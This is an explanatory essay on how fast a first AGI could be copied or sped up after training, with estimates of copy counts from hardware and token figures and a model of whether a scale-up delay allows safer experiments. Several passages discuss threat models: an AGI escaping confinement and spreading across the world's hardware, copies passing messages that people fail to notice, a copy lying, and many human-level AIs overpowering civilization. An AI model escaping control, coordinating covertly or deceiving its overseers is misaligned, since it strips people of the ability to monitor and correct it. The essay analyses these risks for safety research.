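# How fast a first AGI could be scaled up after training, and whether the delay makes experiments with it safer

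## What does it mean to scale up an AGI after it has been trained?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. How many copies of a first AGI can run after training depends on the available hardware. The only machine in the world that can hold it might be the one it is already running on, or its developers might own enough chips to run a million copies from the first day. In the first case, scaling up the AGI would mean building more machines or getting it to work on cheaper ones. The time this takes may affect how safely people can study the AGI while it is still rare.

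Kaj Sotala's post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that building more capable AI systems sooner might help the people trying to make them safe. In 2022, a commenter on the post asked readers to suppose that somebody could build an AGI in 1999 or 2009, but that it needed a specialized, expensive supercomputer, and the world had only one or two of them. The commenter asked whether the world would be better off that way than if AGI came only in 2029, when "dozens or billions of machines" could run it.

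The commenter replied that not having a "hardware overhang" (roughly, a stock of suitable machines already available) "makes your planet much safer", but how much it helps depends on how quickly researchers could scale the system, either by building more supercomputers or by generalizing the code to run on more conventional machines. If scaling takes years or decades, people can experiment on the AGI in relative safety. If it takes months, the commenter expected that "the world ends in ~ 2000 or ~ 2010", depending on when the AGI arrives.

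Those dates leave roughly a year, from an AGI in 1999 to the end of the world in about 2000, for building the new machines or rewriting the code and for the catastrophe itself. The commenter did not say at what point between months and years the outlook changes, and gave no argument for either half of the conditional. The usual thought is that a few copies can do less damage than many, and that people get longer to learn from them. The AGI of 1999 is scarcer than the AGI of 2029, but it also arrives when the world has had thirty years less to prepare, and the reply deals only with the scarcity.

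### What the supercomputer stipulation removes

The question assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AGI could not make a botnet of itself out of PCs or conventional servers, or that such a botnet would improve its abilities by less than a factor of two. A botnet is a network of many ordinary computers working together, usually without their owners' knowledge.

It is not obvious what doubling an ability means. On the most natural reading, all the world's scattered computers together would add less than one more supercomputer would. The scenario already allows for one or two supercomputers, so a gain of that size hardly changes it.

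The thought experiment depends on this condition. Even in 1999 the world had a great many computers, and a program that ran well on them could have spread as fast as its files could be transferred, whether its owners, a thief or the AGI itself copied it. Under the condition, the number of AGIs equals the number of special machines, and adding another AGI requires people to fund and manufacture another machine.

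Under the weaker version of the condition, however, a botnet that adds little to the AGI's abilities might still keep a slow version of it running after somebody switches off the supercomputer. So although the condition rules out rapid growth, it doesn't guarantee that the owners can end the experiment.

The question and the reply are also in some tension. The questioner ruled out ordinary machines, but the reply listed "generalizing our code to run on more conventional machines" as one of two ways the AGI might multiply. The two comments are consistent only if ordinary machines are ruled out on the first day but may become usable later. The main unknown is then how long that would take.

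### Training, weights, inference and copies

The exchange describes a program tied to a machine. Present-day AI systems have several parts, some of which take far more resources to reproduce than others, so "scaling" is ambiguous unless we specify which part we mean.

Training is the one-off computation that produces a model. Many chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The weights are then stored in a file. Inference is running the trained model to do work, and a copy is one running instance, working on its own task. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can start a copy.

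Copying the file costs almost nothing, so hardware limits how many copies can run. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights are worth less when a model needs a lot of computation each time it runs, because the thief still has to pay for that computation.

Training recent large language models has taken far more hardware than running a copy of one. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and that about eight can run it. If so, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies at once. The reader expected this gap to grow because tripling a model's size triples the computation needed to run it but multiplies the computation needed to train it by nine, since a larger model also needs more data.

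Developers who train a model this way therefore have enough computing power to run many copies of it on the day they finish. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes this in his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that once training is over, the same hardware could run millions of copies, a number he says fits the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

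Hardware that can train a system can generally run at least one copy of it, but the thought experiment requires that the imagined supercomputer of 1999 run no more than one. This could happen if the machine trained its AGI over a very long time and then needed its whole capacity to keep that AGI thinking at a useful pace. The scenario is coherent but requires strong assumptions, and anyone who applies the 2022 argument to a real AGI has to explain why running it would take so much computing power.

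### Three uses for more hardware

If the owners of a finished AGI get more computing power, they can use it to run more copies, run copies faster, or do more computation for each answer.

More copies can work on more tasks at once. In Amodei's description, each of the millions of copies can act independently on unrelated work. Their numbers may make them dangerous even without superhuman intelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that human-level AIs could threaten civilization by quickly coming to rival it in total population and resources.

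Running each copy faster helps with jobs whose steps must be done in order. A hundred workers will not finish such a job a hundred times sooner, but one worker at a hundred times the speed might. Amodei estimates that a model would likely work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he notes that the physical world, or the software the model interacts with, may respond too slowly for it to make full use of that speed.

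Spending more computation on each answer, known as inference scaling, makes the answers better. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, lists the main techniques: sampling many answers to the same question, letting the model reason longer before it replies, and running larger ensembles. This can cost as much as a small training run.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, provides a clean measurement of the effect. It combines a trained network with a search procedure that runs the network thousands of times to look ahead. Ord reports that the final version had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 with the network alone. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The same weights therefore played either at the level of a strong professional or far above any human, depending on how much computation went into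 each move.

Gains are less dramatic outside Go, which has exact rules and a definite winner. For language models, Ord cites estimates that using ten times more computation per task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more in the initial phase of training, and that the gains often flatten out after a few more factors of ten. The gains are largest where somebody can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming.

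The owners of the lone supercomputer cannot run a second copy of the AGI, but they can let the first one work on a single hard problem for a month. Scarce hardware therefore limits the AGI's total work much more tightly than it limits the quality of its best answer.

All three uses draw on the same chips, and a little arithmetic shows how they compete. Let *C* be the computation that the available hardware can do in a day, and *c* the computation that the system needs for what a skilled person does in a day. If the hardware runs *n* copies at *s* times human speed, then

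*n* × *s* = *C* / *c*,

and either side of the equation gives the person-days of work that the system does each day. Take an invented case in which the chips support a million copies at ten times human speed, or ten million person-days of work a day. The owners might prefer 100,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. (Real chips do not exchange numbers for speed quite so freely, and past some point extra hardware stops making a single copy any faster.)

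Now suppose the system reaches human level only by using a hundred times more computation on everything it does. Then *c* rises a hundredfold and the total falls to 100,000 person-days. That could be 10,000 copies at the old speed, or the full million at a tenth of human speed. Ord uses the same factor of a hundred and likewise concludes that the new model can at first take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally able model whose ability came entirely from training.

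Training a better successor differs from scaling up because it produces new weights, with abilities that the old ones lacked, and requires more computation and research. Distillation can be either kind of step. Developers usually use it to train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The weights are new, but the purpose is to get roughly the old abilities at a lower running cost, so for the question of how fast an AGI spreads, this counts as scaling up. Developers can also use distillation to make a more capable model. AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network to reproduce the moves that it had found with the help of search, then ran the search again with the improved network, and kept repeating the cycle. In each round, the network learned to produce those moves with less computation and the system became a stronger player, so this counts as training a successor.

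### Scale-up delay and hardware overhang

The scale-up delay is the time between the first working AGI and the point at which very many copies, or much faster ones, can run. The delay is over once the owners could run a million copies, even if they choose to run ten. "Very many" is vague, and the length of the delay depends on what number it means. Going from two supercomputers to a few dozen requires placing orders and waiting. Reaching billions of machines is hardly conceivable unless the AGI runs on computers that people already own for other reasons. The questioner in 2022 mentioned both "dozens" and "billions", and the respondent did not choose between them.

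A hardware overhang is the usual cause of a delay close to zero. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once the first system exists, there will probably be many as soon as people switch that hardware to running them. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software is developed before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first powerful AI is then very expensive, and such systems stay rare for as long as that is true. The supercomputer of 1999 is an extreme example.

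Other writers use the term differently, which has caused much confusion. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, another LessWrong post, reports that its author asked some friends what the term meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. It prefers to say that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term in a similar way, since it asks whether a legal cap on training would lead to a sudden jump once the cap was lifted. That question concerns how soon a better model arrives, whereas the 2022 exchange concerns how many copies of a finished model can run. Only the older AI Impacts definition fits the exchange.

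Even on that definition, whether an overhang exists depends on the software as much as on the machines. The computers of 1999 were not an overhang for an AGI that could not use them. If a programmer had found a way to make it run well on a PC, those computers would have become an overhang immediately, without any new chips. Of the two routes in the 2022 reply, building supercomputers adds a few machines at a time, while porting (making the same model run on a different or cheaper kind of machine) can make existing machines usable.

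Ord describes a feedback loop in which an AGI that costs much less to run than a human worker earns a profit from the start, and its owners can spend that profit on more chips and more copies. Ord also says the loop might fail to start if developers reach human level by using much more computation on each answer, because each tenfold increase in computation may raise the running cost up to tenfold. The AGI might then initially cost more than people who could do the same work. During that period, researchers could use it for safety studies and for demonstrations to policymakers, before it had transformed anything.

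## Why would a slow scale-up be safer than a fast one?

A period in which the first AGI is rare does not by itself make the world safer. That conclusion takes several further claims, which the 2022 exchange did not spell out. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The harm an AGI can do grows with the number of its copies and with their speed.
2. While only a few copies exist, people can watch them and switch them off.
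3. Experiments on those few copies yield lessons that still hold when there are many.
4. People learn the lessons before the many copies arrive.

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the early experiments would be safe, and premises 3 and 4 that they would be useful. If the experiments are safe but useless, the delay only postpones the catastrophe.

### What the premises assume

Premise 1 is plausible because a million workers get more done than one, whatever their goal. The number of owners also matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cheap and abundant hardware would let more organizations, perhaps even small or low-budget teams, create a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). The paper is about building such a system, but much the same applies to running copies of a finished one, because each additional owner might be careless or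 malicious.

The argument works only if one copy of an AGI is much less dangerous than a million, though harm doesn't have to be proportional to the number of copies. Only evidence about what a single AGI could do on its own can show whether one copy is that much less dangerous.

Premise 2 is appealing when the AGI can run on only one or two supercomputers, because their owners know where every copy is and can cut the power. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) were sceptical of relying on confinement because it would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. That worry is weaker for an AGI that is only about as able as its keepers. They also pointed out that if one team has built and successfully confined such an AI, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious. The premise therefore requires that only a few copies exist worldwide,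 which one careful laboratory cannot ensure.

Another difficulty is that an AGI that escaped its owners' control might scale up suddenly. A footnote in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) mentions an argument that an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much or all of the world's hardware at once. If so, the number of copies would stay at one or two while the owners kept control, then jump when they lost it. The 2022 thought experiment excluded this by assuming that ordinary computers were of little use to the AGI, but a real AGI might be able to use them.

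Premise 3 is easier to satisfy for copying than for training a successor. The millionth copy has the same weights as the first, so if researchers find that the first one lies under certain conditions, they can expect the others to do so too. But they can't learn from one copy how a million behave together, such as whether they pass each other messages that people fail to notice or all make the same mistake on the same day.

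Problems of that sort are a reason to scale up in stages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about ability. It argues that if AI went in a single jump from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, there would very likely be some major problem that nobody had foreseen. A jump from one copy to a million could also bring surprises, even after ten years of studying the one. Growing to ten copies and then a thousand along the way would give people more chances to notice trouble than waiting just as long and then adding all the copies at once. The 2022 argument considers only the length of the delay, but how the number of copies grows during that time seems to matter too.

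Premise 4 raises most of the factual questions. It depends on how many copies could run on the day training ends, how quickly people could find or build more machines, how quickly they could port the system to cheaper ones, and whether the AGI could speed any of this up. It also depends on how much researchers could learn from a scarce system in the time available. It makes sense to ask whether people should build AGI early, or slow its spread on purpose, only if all four premises hold.

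### Comparing two times

Premise 4 is that people can learn enough to run many copies safely before the scale-up delay ends. The commenter in 2022 counted a delay of years or decades as good and one of months as bad, but didn't estimate how long the learning would take. A delay of four months would be ample if the learning took three weeks, while a delay of thirty years would be too short if it took fifty.

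In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI lab that has to limit the risk of irreversibly losing human control. The chance of this happening in a given month, if it hasn't happened already, must stay below a fixed ceiling. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all of the lab's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, made up of 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

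At Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research, the lab can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. It needs more than 57% of that productivity, because at 57% the learning alone would take all of its computing power for the full 30 months and leave none for development. At half the fitted value, the learning would take about 34 months, past the deadline. The scenario's main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in terms of hazard. That makes *L* harder to estimate than *D*, which at least depends on things people can count, such as chips.

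Gan's deadline is for training a stronger model, not for copying an existing one, but the reasoning about learning can be adapted. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows month by month and lowers the hazard from every later model. Under its assumptions, a year of research at the lab's normal level of effort, with 5% of its computing power going to safety, cuts later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Because the knowledge builds up gradually, with no single point at which people have learned "enough", even a short delay has some value.

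But waiting has its own dangers. Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. Pausing development stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. Owners who kept a scarce AGI running for experiments would still face state hazard.

A simple version of this model includes all four premises. Let *h* be the monthly hazard while the AGI is scarce and *H* the monthly hazard once there are many copies, both measured before any safety research. Suppose that research reduces both at a steady rate σ, so that after *t* months each has shrunk by a factor of *e*^(−σ*t*). If the copies arrive after *D* months, the total hazard, added up over all future time, is

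[*h* + (*H* − *h*) × *e*^(−σ*D*)] / σ.

Premise 1 is that *H* is larger than *h*. If they were equal, *D* would drop out of the formula and the delay would make no difference. Premise 2 is that *h* is small, which matters because no delay can bring the total below *h*/σ. Premise 3 is that research on the scarce system reduces *H* as well as *h*. Premise 4 is that σ × *D* is large. Only the product matters, so a long delay with slow learning may reduce the total no more than a short delay with fast learning.

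To see how much this matters, suppose that the scarce AGI carries a hazard of 0.1% a month and the many copies 10% a month. These two numbers are invented. Gan's fitted value for σ, at the lab's normal level of effort, is 0.086 per month. The probability that a catastrophe ever happens is then:

| Scale-up delay | Gan's learning rate | Half that rate | A tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 90% | almost 100% |
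| 6 months | 50% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 5 years | 2% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 20 years | 1% | 2% | 79% |

At Gan's learning rate, a two-year delay removes most of the danger. If researchers learn a tenth as fast, the world is worse off even after a twenty-year delay than it would be with the faster learning and no delay. The model favors delay in one respect, because it assumes that researchers never run out of things to learn from a handful of copies. We therefore need an estimate of how fast people learn before we can draw conclusions about safety from the commenter's contrast between months and decades.

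### Shulman and Sandberg's argument from 2010

The 2022 exchange assumed that the first AGI was scarce. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had given a reason why it might or might not be in their 2010 paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The paper starts from an argument, versions of which several AI researchers had made, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. According to this argument, computer hardware will keep improving exponentially until more processing power than the human brain has is cheap, and the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades.

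Sandberg's summary of his conference talk with Shulman, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), says that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to working software. Shulman and Sandberg examined the evidence for that step and found the link fairly weak in many fields. More hardware had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to bring bigger ones. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without matching growth in machine intelligence.

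They suggested that progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to follow one another. In that case, 10,000 people working for a year probably could not do what 1,000 people could do in ten. (This was before large language models. Gan's models from 2026 treat computing power as a leading lab's main input.)

What happens after the first human-level AI then depends on which of the two, hardware or software, was holding it back.

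If hardware was the bottleneck, researchers will have built the first AGI about as soon as they could afford a big enough machine. It will take up nearly all the computing power the project can pay for, on something like the largest supercomputer of its day, leaving little for more copies. Further growth has to wait for new hardware, so at first it is only as fast as Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to get exponentially cheaper.

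If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was good enough to run an AGI. When somebody has the missing insight, there will be far more computing power available than one AGI needs, and its owners will be able to run many copies, or fast ones, immediately.

Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that in some year a project can just afford the hardware for one human-level AI. If the software is ready, the project gets its AI that year, and twenty years later the same budget pays for about 1,000 copies. If the software takes twenty years longer, the project starts with about 1,000 copies. Both cases reach 1,000 copies in the same year, but only in the first have people had twenty years to study a working AI. In the second case, known as a hardware overhang, the scale-up delay has passed before there is any AI to experiment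 on.

This is also why Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) that is both late and smooth. Anyone who expects it late has to explain the delay. If cheap hardware were enough, AI would come soon after the hardware did. So missing software must be causing the delay, and hardware accumulates in the meantime, which makes the eventual transition sharp.

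There seem to be at least two exceptions to this. Hardware might stop improving for a long time, so that little computing power is spare even though AI arrives late. Or human-level AI might need far more computation than people expected, and arrive late because it has to wait for hardware. Both depart from the original argument's assumption of steady progress towards cheap human-level hardware.

A more serious gap is that the 2010 argument, at least in Sandberg's summary, does not separate the hardware needed to create an AI from the hardware needed to run it. A developer could need all the chips it can afford to train an AI, and then have enough to run thousands of copies once training ends. Even though hardware was the bottleneck, as in the gentle case, the copies would appear at once, as in the sharp one.

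Sandberg thought sharp transitions were dangerous partly for reasons other than the number of copies. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever developed them first would gain so much that rivals would be tempted to cut corners on safety. If software seemed to be the bottleneck, societies could set up institutions in advance to contain arms races, or even slow Moore's law deliberately, but Sandberg admitted there is little incentive to maintain elaborate protections against something that seems unlikely. The alternative was to aim for an earlier, hardware-limited transition, perhaps by speeding up work on brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer.

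The two cases are the ends of a range. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures where an AGI falls on it by "physical headroom", which is the computing capacity available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the capacity that an AGI requires. Burtsev assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much capacity as AGI and that the available capacity grows at a rate of 25% a year. In the simulation, the software takes about twelve years to get from AGI to superintelligence, and by then capacity has grown roughly nineteenfold.

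A starting headroom of 8 therefore becomes about 150, which is more than the hundred required, so hardware never causes a delay. A headroom of 2 becomes only about 38, so the software has to wait for more hardware. With a headroom of 0.75, the wait begins before AGI. Burtsev asks when a stronger system can run, but the same ratio also gives a rough count of copies. With a headroom of 8, the owners could run about eight AGIs on the first day and would need new hardware for a ninth. AGIs would then be less scarce than in the 2022 thought experiment, but there would be no overhang of millions.

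### Computing overhang and Bostrom's equation

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom called the software-limited case a "computing overhang". They expected that copies of the AI could spread across the available hardware until they outnumbered people, and that the copies might think thousands or millions of times faster than people do. An overhang increases both the number of copies and their speed, and both bear on premise 1.

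In their account, either overhang or recursive self-improvement could make the transition sudden. In recursive self-improvement, an AI that is good at designing AI systems improves itself, and the improved version then does the same. The two dangers are separate, because a million copies could appear without any of them getting smarter, and a single copy on one machine might still find ways to improve its own code.

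Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* puts both into one equation, which a LessWrong reading-group post, *Superintelligence 6*, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Bostrom calls the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve, could be low for hardware, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. Optimization power, the effort going into making the system smarter, would meanwhile increase, at first because a human-level AI attracts interest and investment, and later because the AI does most of the work itself. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though a slow one remains possible.

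The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how the two quantities change. For hardware, recalcitrance stays low as long as there are idle machines to buy or rent. Once those are gone, it rises sharply because any more machines have to be manufactured. A scale-up is slow when the idle machines are already gone by the time the first AGI arrives.

Some members of the reading group thought this was the normal case. One commenter asked why anybody would have a human-level AI that could read extremely fast but had not read most of the internet before reaching that level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising if the developers were not already using a lot of it. According to another comment, overhangs of hardware and of reading material both seem likely to have been used up already, and are one-off events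 anyway.

One possible reply is that human-level AI may arrive suddenly, through a method that does not work at all until it works completely, so earlier, weaker systems would have had no use for the extra machines. The commenter who suggested this conceded that the sudden break would itself need explaining. The same commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. This would help nine people in a basement a great deal, but would hardly help a government project that already has all the money it can use.

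This is a serious objection to the idea that idle hardware would let an AI go from human level to far beyond it. If the objection is right, it also supports the part of Shulman and Sandberg's argument that predicts a more gradual transition when hardware is the limit, because a project already using all the hardware it can get is limited by hardware.

The argument that a hardware overhang happens only once and is then used up is less convincing as a reason to expect few copies. A single jump from one copy to a million would be enough to end the period of safe experiments. If the developers used their extra hardware for a larger model that needs all of those chips whenever it runs, none are left for a second copy. But if they used it for a longer training run, the chips become free when the run ends.

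## How many copies could run on the day training ends?

When a training run ends, the chips used for it are free to run the finished model. A rough estimate of how many copies they can run depends only on how much text the model was trained on and how long training took. The model's size and the number of chips don't affect the estimate.

### A formula for the number of copies

Large language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chips multiply each of the model's *N* parameters (the numbers in its weights) by another number and add up the results, which takes about 2*N* operations. During training, they also calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

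If the training lasted *T* seconds, the cluster did 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Suppose that it runs the finished model just as efficiently, at 2*N* operations per token. It can then process

(6*ND* / *T*) / 2*N* = 3*D* / *T* tokens per second.

The number of copies that could run on the training cluster doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more operations per token but also took a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time.

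Suppose a model trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. During training, the cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second. Running the model takes a third as much compute per token, so the same cluster can then process about 10 million tokens a second. If each copy processes 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about a million copies.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. On that estimate, ten tokens per second is close to the speed of human thought. The copies would also work through nights and weekends.

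By the same formula, a cluster just big enough to run one copy at 10 tokens per second would have needed about 285,000 years to train the model on 30 trillion tokens. A lone copy would be more plausible if the AGI learned from very little data. If it trained for 100 days on only 30 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred books, one copy would take up the whole cluster. People learn from far less text than language models do, so an AGI with a different design might too. This could be a starting point for arguing that a first AGI would be as scarce as the one in the 2022 thought experiment.

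For models like today's, larger training runs tend to allow more copies to run. With a hundred times more computation, developers typically use ten times more parameters and ten times more data. If the run takes no longer than before, the number of copies that can run when it ends goes up tenfold.

### Why running a model is less efficient than training it

The estimate assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, which they usually aren't. During training the text already exists, so the chips can process huge amounts of it at once. When a model writes, it has to finish each token before starting the next. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

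Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with openly available weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them. That time is the same whether the rack is generating text for one copy or several hundred, so serving many copies together reduces the reading time per copy. In the simplest version of the calculation, where each copy has 8,000 tokens of text to take in, the rack's total output rises with the number of copies, up to about 870.

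When a machine runs a single copy of a language model, most of its computing capacity sits idle while it loads the weights, so its owners can run many more copies on it at little extra cost. If the first AGI worked like this, one or two supercomputers might each hold hundreds of copies rather than just one.

Each copy does add some work for the chips, which have to store intermediate results for all the text that the copy has taken in so far (the KV cache) and reread them for every new token. Copies also read far more text than they write, and the 10 million tokens per second in the example have to cover both reading and writing.

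Estimates of the overall loss vary. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumes that chips run at about 10% of their rated speed when serving users and 30% across all of a company's computing. Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% for OpenAI. If chips run at 30% of their rated speed in training and 10% in inference, the million copies in the example become about 350,000.

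However, a developer usually has more chips than it uses for training. The AI 2027 supplement estimates that training runs take up about 40% of a leading company's computing power in 2024–2026. A company that used all its chips to run its new AGI would have two and a half times as many as it used for training, which brings the 350,000 copies back up to almost 900,000. It might not want to do that, because research on better models also needs chips. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company spends only 6% of its computing power on running AI researchers.

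The supplement also shows that making each copy faster reduces total output. Its example uses 1,000 chips of a type that might exist in 2027, with about as much computing capacity as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The fast copies are 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by 93%.

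It may also be hard to say when training ends. The formula treats training as one pass through a fixed body of text. But developers now spend much of their computing power on later stages, in which they run a great many copies of the model on tasks and reinforce what worked. They also use existing models to write training data for the next ones. The supplement forecasts that these later stages will take at least 90% of the computation in training runs in 2027. If so, large numbers of copies will already be running when anyone first notices that the model has become an AGI.

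### How many copies could the world's chips run?

In its model of inference capacity, published in May 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Kimi K2.6 runs on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI divides the work into reading the input and writing the output. For each stage, it calculates how long the arithmetic would take and how long moving the data would take, and uses the longer time. It then allows for two common ways of saving time. While the chips wait for data during writing, they can use their spare arithmetic capacity to read the next inputs. A small model can also draft several tokens for the large model to check in one step.

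Epoch AI estimated how far real chips fall short of the theory by comparing its predictions with 111 test runs of a closely related model. The predictions fit best when they assumed that chips do arithmetic at 65% of the rated speed and move data at 30%, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds for each token.

The table gives results for requests that each produce 1,000 tokens of output. The last column divides the total by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept. Epoch AI estimates that this is about four times the speed of human thought.

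| Input for each request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

With 16 times as much input, the number of copies falls by a factor of 40. The KV cache for one copy grows from about 280 megabytes to about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it for each new token. They also have more input to process for each token of output, and relating each token to all the earlier ones takes more arithmetic. The bottom row may be the most relevant, because an AGI working on long projects needs a lot of input.

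However, that row is probably too pessimistic for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Epoch AI assumes that each request starts from scratch, but an agent keeps most of its material from one step to the next, so the chips don't have to process it again.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) takes this into account. The testing company replays recorded sessions in which agents fix problems in software, and counts how many of them a system can serve at once. Their inputs average about 27,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA, each GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second when it runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model. The world's 1.5 million GB300s could therefore have served about 86 million. This fits well with the 170 million in the middle row of the table, since the GB300s supply roughly half of the capacity there. (The two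 calculations use different models and slightly different speeds, so some of the agreement may be luck.)

The older H200 chip served only 1.4 agents in the same test. A developer with 100,000 H200s could run about 140,000 agents, while one with 100,000 GB300s could run nearly 6 million. Artificial Analysis cautions that it set up the H200 system itself, whereas NVIDIA tuned the newer one, so better tuning may explain part of the gap. Even so, the number of copies on the first day will depend a lot on how new the chips are.

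These totals are for the whole world, and for models that nobody would call an AGI. Epoch AI rates Kimi K2.6 about as highly as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. Suppose that an AGI needs ten times as much computation per token and that its developer controls a fifth of the chips. The table's range of 14 million to 570 million copies then falls to about 290,000 to 11 million. The calculation counts only the chips that existed in late 2025, and capacity has been more than tripling each year.

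### Copies and workers

A copy that produces tokens at the speed of human thought will still work more slowly than a person if it needs more tokens to do the same job. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI shows how much this matters. In 2025 the company had the computing capacity of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. From this and ChatGPT usage figures, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

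Epoch AI assumes that a person thinking for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing OpenAI's daily token count by that figure gives 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only the kinds of tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

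The cluster that trained on 30 trillion tokens runs at 10 million tokens per second, or about 900 billion a day. By the second method, that is enough to do the work of between 110,000 and 1.1 million people. A million copies may therefore do the work of far fewer than a million people, even though they run around the clock.

Amodei's prediction of millions of copies, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, is more ambitious. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares such an AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. That comparison is better read as a metaphor than as a count of copies.

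A million copies running at ten times the speed of human thought would need about 80 million tokens per second, eight times the output of the example cluster. A company with a fifth of the capacity in Epoch AI's model could produce 1.2 billion tokens per second with inputs of 25,000 tokens, or 100 million with inputs of 128,000. It could therefore run a million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 at ten times human speed, though only barely with the longer inputs. To run them at a hundred times human speed, it would need the shorter inputs and chips that lost little efficiency when running each copy that fast. Amodei's "millions" are believable if an AGI costs about as much to run as the large models of 2026, but much less so if it costs ten or a hundred times more.

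### An AGI that has to think for a long time

Each copy might well need more computation if developers reach human level through inference scaling. If each answer takes a hundred times more computation, the million copies in the example become 10,000.

The 1% figure in Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) comes from comparing a developer who relies on more inference with one who gets the same ability from more training. Judging by his own numbers, the gap seems smaller on equal hardware. His rule of thumb is that ten times more inference is worth about five times more training, so a hundred times more inference is worth about 25 times more training. That much extra training would usually mean a model with five times as many parameters, which takes five times as much compute to run. On the same chips, the developer who relied on inference could therefore run 5% as many copies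 as the other.

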